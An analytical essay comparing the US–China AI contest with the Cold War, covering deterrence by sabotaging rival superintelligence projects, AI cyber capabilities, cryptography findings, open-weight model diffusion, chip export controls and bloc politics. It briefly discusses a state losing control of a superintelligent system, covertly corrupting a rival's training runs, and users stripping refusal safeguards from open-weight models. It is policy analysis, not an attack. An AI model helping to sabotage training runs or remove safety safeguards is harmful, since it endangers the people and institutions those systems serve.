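Private ownership alone is a weak contrast between the AI competition and the Cold War, because private firms also built Cold War weapons and sometimes opposed the government. DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the owners sued and the Supreme Court ruled for them.

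Funding is a better contrast. DuPont worked at cost plus a fee of one dollar in a government-owned plant, and no maker of nuclear missiles could sell them to the public. In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development, compared with about a fifth in recent years. The chip industry also began with government money, as military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made in 1962. Washington could slow a missile programme by cutting its budget, but to slow AI companies it would have to regulate them against the wishes of their investors and customers.

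### The case for an enabling technology

The Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic over military uses of a model that office workers also use to write reports. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, calls AI an enabling technology because it has such varied uses. A missile is built to damage a target, but the same image-recognition method can label holiday photographs or footage from a military drone. Horowitz argues that an army gains an advantage mostly by reorganising itself around such a technology. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first planned to use its aircraft as spotters for battleships, but the American and Japanese navies changed naval warfare by turning carriers into floating airfields.

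Horowitz was less certain about how long an inventor's lead would last. Rivals could catch up quickly if military AI stayed close to commercial products. The leaders would keep their advantage if the most useful military systems came out of defence laboratories, or if only the richest could afford the computing power. Spending on data centres has since made that last condition more plausible, though Chinese developers' free release of powerful models makes it less so. Horowitz also wrote only about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as playing the board game Go. Today's leading models are much more general, so his conclusions may not apply to them.

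Paul Scharre reaches a similar view in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the industrial revolution to show how a technology that is not a weapon can still change the balance of power. Output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but rose by only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. Scharre still worries that governments afraid of falling behind will deploy military AI before testing it properly.

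The political scientist Jeffrey Ding develops the economic argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the benefits of a general-purpose technology come slowly, as thousands of firms learn to use it. Many accounts of great-power competition assume instead that a country rises by inventing the key technology and dominating the new industry around it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine methods across its industries. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers.

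If Ding is right, when an American or Chinese laboratory reaches a milestone matters less than how many hospitals, factories and army units can use the result a decade later. But his cases all involve technologies that people had to adopt and improve themselves. AI that could do most of that work itself might spread faster and give its first owner a lead that electricity could not.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

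*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what could happen if a state built superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might get there by having AI systems do AI research, with each generation building a better one, until years of progress took months. The first state to succeed could then dominate every other state, perhaps by finding a way to disable their nuclear forces. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.

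Both outcomes threaten a rival's survival, so the rival has a strong reason to act before the project succeeds. It could first spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or the data centres with cyber weapons, and finally with missiles. In mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat of these attacks deters each government from attempting such a project. To make the standoff more stable, the three recommend building data centres away from cities, making clear in advance which acts would lead to which responses, and eventually allowing inspections. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since a huge and visible government programme would invite this kind of sabotage.

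The most serious difficulty with mutual assured AI malfunction is that it has to deter research, and sabotage has to come before the research succeeds. Mutual assured destruction deterred an attack with weapons that both sides already had. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and either side could still retaliate from submarines afterwards. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could not reliably tell how close a rival was to succeeding. A government might attack a harmless training run or miss a dangerous one.

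In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that sabotage would hold a rival back. A developer can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of a half-trained model. Many of the targets would be commercial data centres that banks and hospitals rely on, in a nuclear-armed country.

Cold War history gives critics some support. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before its first test in 1949. American officials considered striking China's before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. Defenders of the theory can answer that neither bomb promised permanent dominance, and that a state facing a rival's superintelligence would be more desperate. They may be right, but the greater likelihood of an attack would not make restraint more certain.

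### Mythos and the cryptography findings

Anthropic's models have since provided a partial test of whether AI is a weapon. In April 2026 the company, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, released the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

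These results fit the enabling-technology view better. The skill that lets a model break into a program also helps it repair one, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). A seven-month lead is short compared with the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and that monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin. But Mythos is only a partial test of the argument for deterrence, which concerns later systems that could extend their own lead, and a seven-month lead might be enough for one of those systems to do so.

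The cryptography findings of late 2026 look more like a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which protects bank payments and military messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, then asked both companies to pause the research, according to a *New York Times* report described in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). If only one state knew how to break a widely used code, it could read its rivals' secrets until they noticed.

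The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

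The NSA had a similar problem in the 1970s, when it tried to restrain university researchers who were publishing new encryption methods. American export law treated most strong encryption as a munition until 1996. Those methods later protected ordinary commerce on the internet. Governments can have good reason to treat one use of a general-purpose technology as a weapon, but the history of encryption suggests that controlling the whole field is much harder.

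### Counting warheads and talking about AI

Arms control between the superpowers depended on objects that each side could count. The 1972 agreement on strategic arms limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, and the 1991 START treaty added inspections and rules for how many warheads to count for each missile. Being able to count them took time, and the "missile gap" scare came before the United States had good satellite pictures.

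A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the building's size gives only a rough idea of what the models inside can do. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same chips. A model's performance also depends on its tools and how long it can work on a problem, and its owner can copy it in hours. Even though the developer of the Mythos model had publicly described its abilities, Epoch AI could establish a clear gain in one hacking skill but not in another. A treaty could limit chips or electricity, but two governments that agreed on those numbers might still disagree about who was ahead.

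Trump and Xi have settled for more modest steps while bargaining over tariffs. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (which the White House now calls "super intelligence") and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

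Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific, requiring each side to notify the other of, for example, an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

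After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is uncertain because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major operations. The agreement also resembles one of the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop in February. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limit than to a company setting it.

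Neither government announced a cap on how capable its models may become. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

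## Open-weight models and countries that deal with both sides

The American lead that Bessent wants to keep is only a few months long, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of the models just behind the leading American ones. Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and China tested its first after nineteen.

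| Country | First nuclear test | Years after the American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 |

Epoch AI measures a similar delay for AI. It combines many test results into one index, then calculates how long ago a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters secret, first matched the current score of the best open-weight model. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap isn't obviously closing.

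*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a similar result. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on tests of cyber skills, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real American lead is probably longer.

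A country's first nuclear test is a different kind of milestone from an AI model's test score. The United States had about 170 warheads when the Soviet Union tested its first, so that test did not make the two countries equal in strength. But each of the five states had to build its own bomb, whereas a single open-weight release lets anyone with the right hardware run the model.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

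DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use and modify it. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came out 130 days after the first American model with an equal score on Raschka's index. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a slower chip for the Chinese market. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers.

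Liu and Widder compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1 in the following months. American officials treated the H800 chip as evidence of a loophole in the export controls, and a House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited the same chip as proof that the controls had failed. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, because the company had lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered R1 but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

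The Cold War came up mainly among politicians. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The study suggests that governments were more inclined than enthusiasts to see R1 as part of a national contest, although Reddit and Zhihu users are not a fair sample of either country's public. It also found that neither government gave up on building more data centres, even though R1 had needed much less computing power than people expected.

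*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably too strong. It contrasts R1 with two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Moonshot AI unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but reported that it beat every other model in its tests. Raschka estimates that K3 was 95 days behind when the weights came out. Krywko's *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Publishing the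 weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Alibaba and Huawei systems could soon run it without Nvidia chips, according to Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (2026).

Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand and of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation (Stan 2026, *White House*). Anthropic released Fable only five weeks before K3 appeared, so any copying probably came late in K3's training.

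The accusation about chips has better support. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, which depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has and leave traces in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) matched the traces in K3 to Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, and the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The match shows which type of chip Moonshot started the model on, and training probably used the same type. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

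Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so even if the documents are genuine, the 32 servers would have about a tenth of the 2,000 to 3,000 chips that Unemployment Labs estimates K3 needed.

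K3 also revived an effort within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, which sells closed models, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, opposed a ban. Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the proposed ban to American fear of losing a monopoly. It also cites an Axios report that American companies were turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper and nearly as good.

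Washington debated banning Chinese open-weight models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By October it had chosen narrower measures, such as restricting government purchases and supporting American open-weight models, as Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. It held back partly because of its relations with Beijing. An official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the export blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

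### Why nobody can recall published weights

An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has downloaded Moonshot's K3 can copy it, share it and run it without contacting the company. Users can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, so the owner can fix faults, block users or switch it off. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). No government could withdraw K3 in this way, because deleting the original files would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

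For this reason, Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an American ban could be nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would still have some effect. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most Americans who use it depend on a company with suitable servers. Large companies would obey a ban, though it would not bind users in other countries.

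A government has more control over models it has yet to see released than over those already public. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

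K3 would therefore stay free, but a developer might need Beijing's permission to publish a more advanced successor. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. If the ministry later becomes stricter, Chinese open-weight models could spread more slowly, and this difference from the Cold War would shrink.

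### Spies, uranium and computing power

Nuclear secrets spread quickly too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

Yet the Soviet Union took another four years to test its copy, mainly because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce enough plutonium. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviets would have tested a bomb by 1951 or 1952 even without spies. American experience also suggests that design was the easier part. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went on producing uranium and plutonium. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons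 experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years.

If materials were the real barrier, the fast spread of AI models may matter less than it seems, because the United States could still control the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it counted, and China had about 15%. The count covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. It also assigned machines to countries by location, so China's share excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

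Chips are a weaker barrier to building AI models than plutonium was to building bombs. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, while a developer trains a model once and can copy it almost for free. A few thousand good chips were apparently enough to train K3. The newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could read started on Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber tests.

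A chip shortage limits a country more when millions of people want to use a model at once, as Moonshot found when it had to turn away subscribers. It also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Supporters of the controls can add that stricter enforcement might widen the gap, since Moonshot seems to have needed banned chips to get so close. That is plausible, but stricter enforcement would mean policing data centres in many countries that also do business with China.

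### Malaysia between the two sides

Cold War alliances left their members much less choice. When Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops invaded. NATO members could disagree with Washington, and France left the alliance's military command in 1966, but none bought its main weapons from Moscow. CoCom included Japan and nearly all of NATO. He and Heeks complain that talk of an AI cold war between two powers misrepresents where AI capability lies, and they call for more research on other countries' strategies.

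Malaysia, for example, deals with both sides. China has long been its largest trading partner, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested in data centres there. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, and the Malaysian government distanced itself from the project within days. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the re-export of American AI chips.

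Chinese companies continued to use American chips in Malaysia. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, worth more than $2.5 billion, were being installed there for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. That is more than ten times as many as K3 seems to have needed. American controls covered shipping chips to China but not using them remotely from China.

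The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule on 16 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify who uses their chips. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

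*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes restrictions on data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. But the rule, as Johnson quotes it, refers to companies "headquartered in countries of concern" and requires data centres to check who owns their customers. This suggests that the rule applies to Chinese companies wherever they rent chips. It took effect at once, but companies with sales under way had 90 days to get the new licences.

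If the department enforces it, Chinese developers will find it harder to train models in Malaysia. But neither account mentions any limit on which models Malaysians may use, so a Malaysian bank could presumably still run K3 on American chips. Enforcement may also depend on the truce with China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

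### Pax Silica, the Paris Call and the non-aligned

The best evidence that blocs are forming is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among friendly countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is not binding, but CoCom had no treaty either, so Pax Silica could still become stricter.

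So far its members have not had to choose one side's AI. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. A year later the US government listed Singapore, a founding signatory, among the countries likely to let chips be diverted to China. The UAE has aligned itself more closely with the United States. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei equipment to win American investment and chips. Yet in 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model, K2 Think, that was also based on Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Washington has had some success in making partners choose between American and Chinese hardware, but much less with models, which cost nothing to download.

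Other agreements do not follow the US–China divide. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it may achieve little. But American companies signed it without their government, which would have been very unusual for a Cold War arms maker.

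Many countries also dealt with both sides during the Cold War. The Non-Aligned Movement held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961 with 25 member states and had about 100 by the late 1980s. India accepted American wheat and Soviet steel mills. In 1962 it agreed to buy Soviet fighter jets, and within months it asked the United States for military help in a war with China. Malaysia joined the movement in 1970, so its present policy continues a Cold War tradition.

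Even the communist bloc split. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb, but it broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year. China tested its own bomb in 1964, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. The Soviet Union could stop helping a partner it no longer trusted, but Moonshot cannot take K3 back from anyone who already has the weights.

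The bigger change is among America's own partners. During the Cold War they gave up little by avoiding Soviet computers, which were worse than Western ones. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union even decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's designs. Chinese models are free and only a few months behind the best American ones, so partners would give up much more if the United States asked them to stop using Chinese AI.
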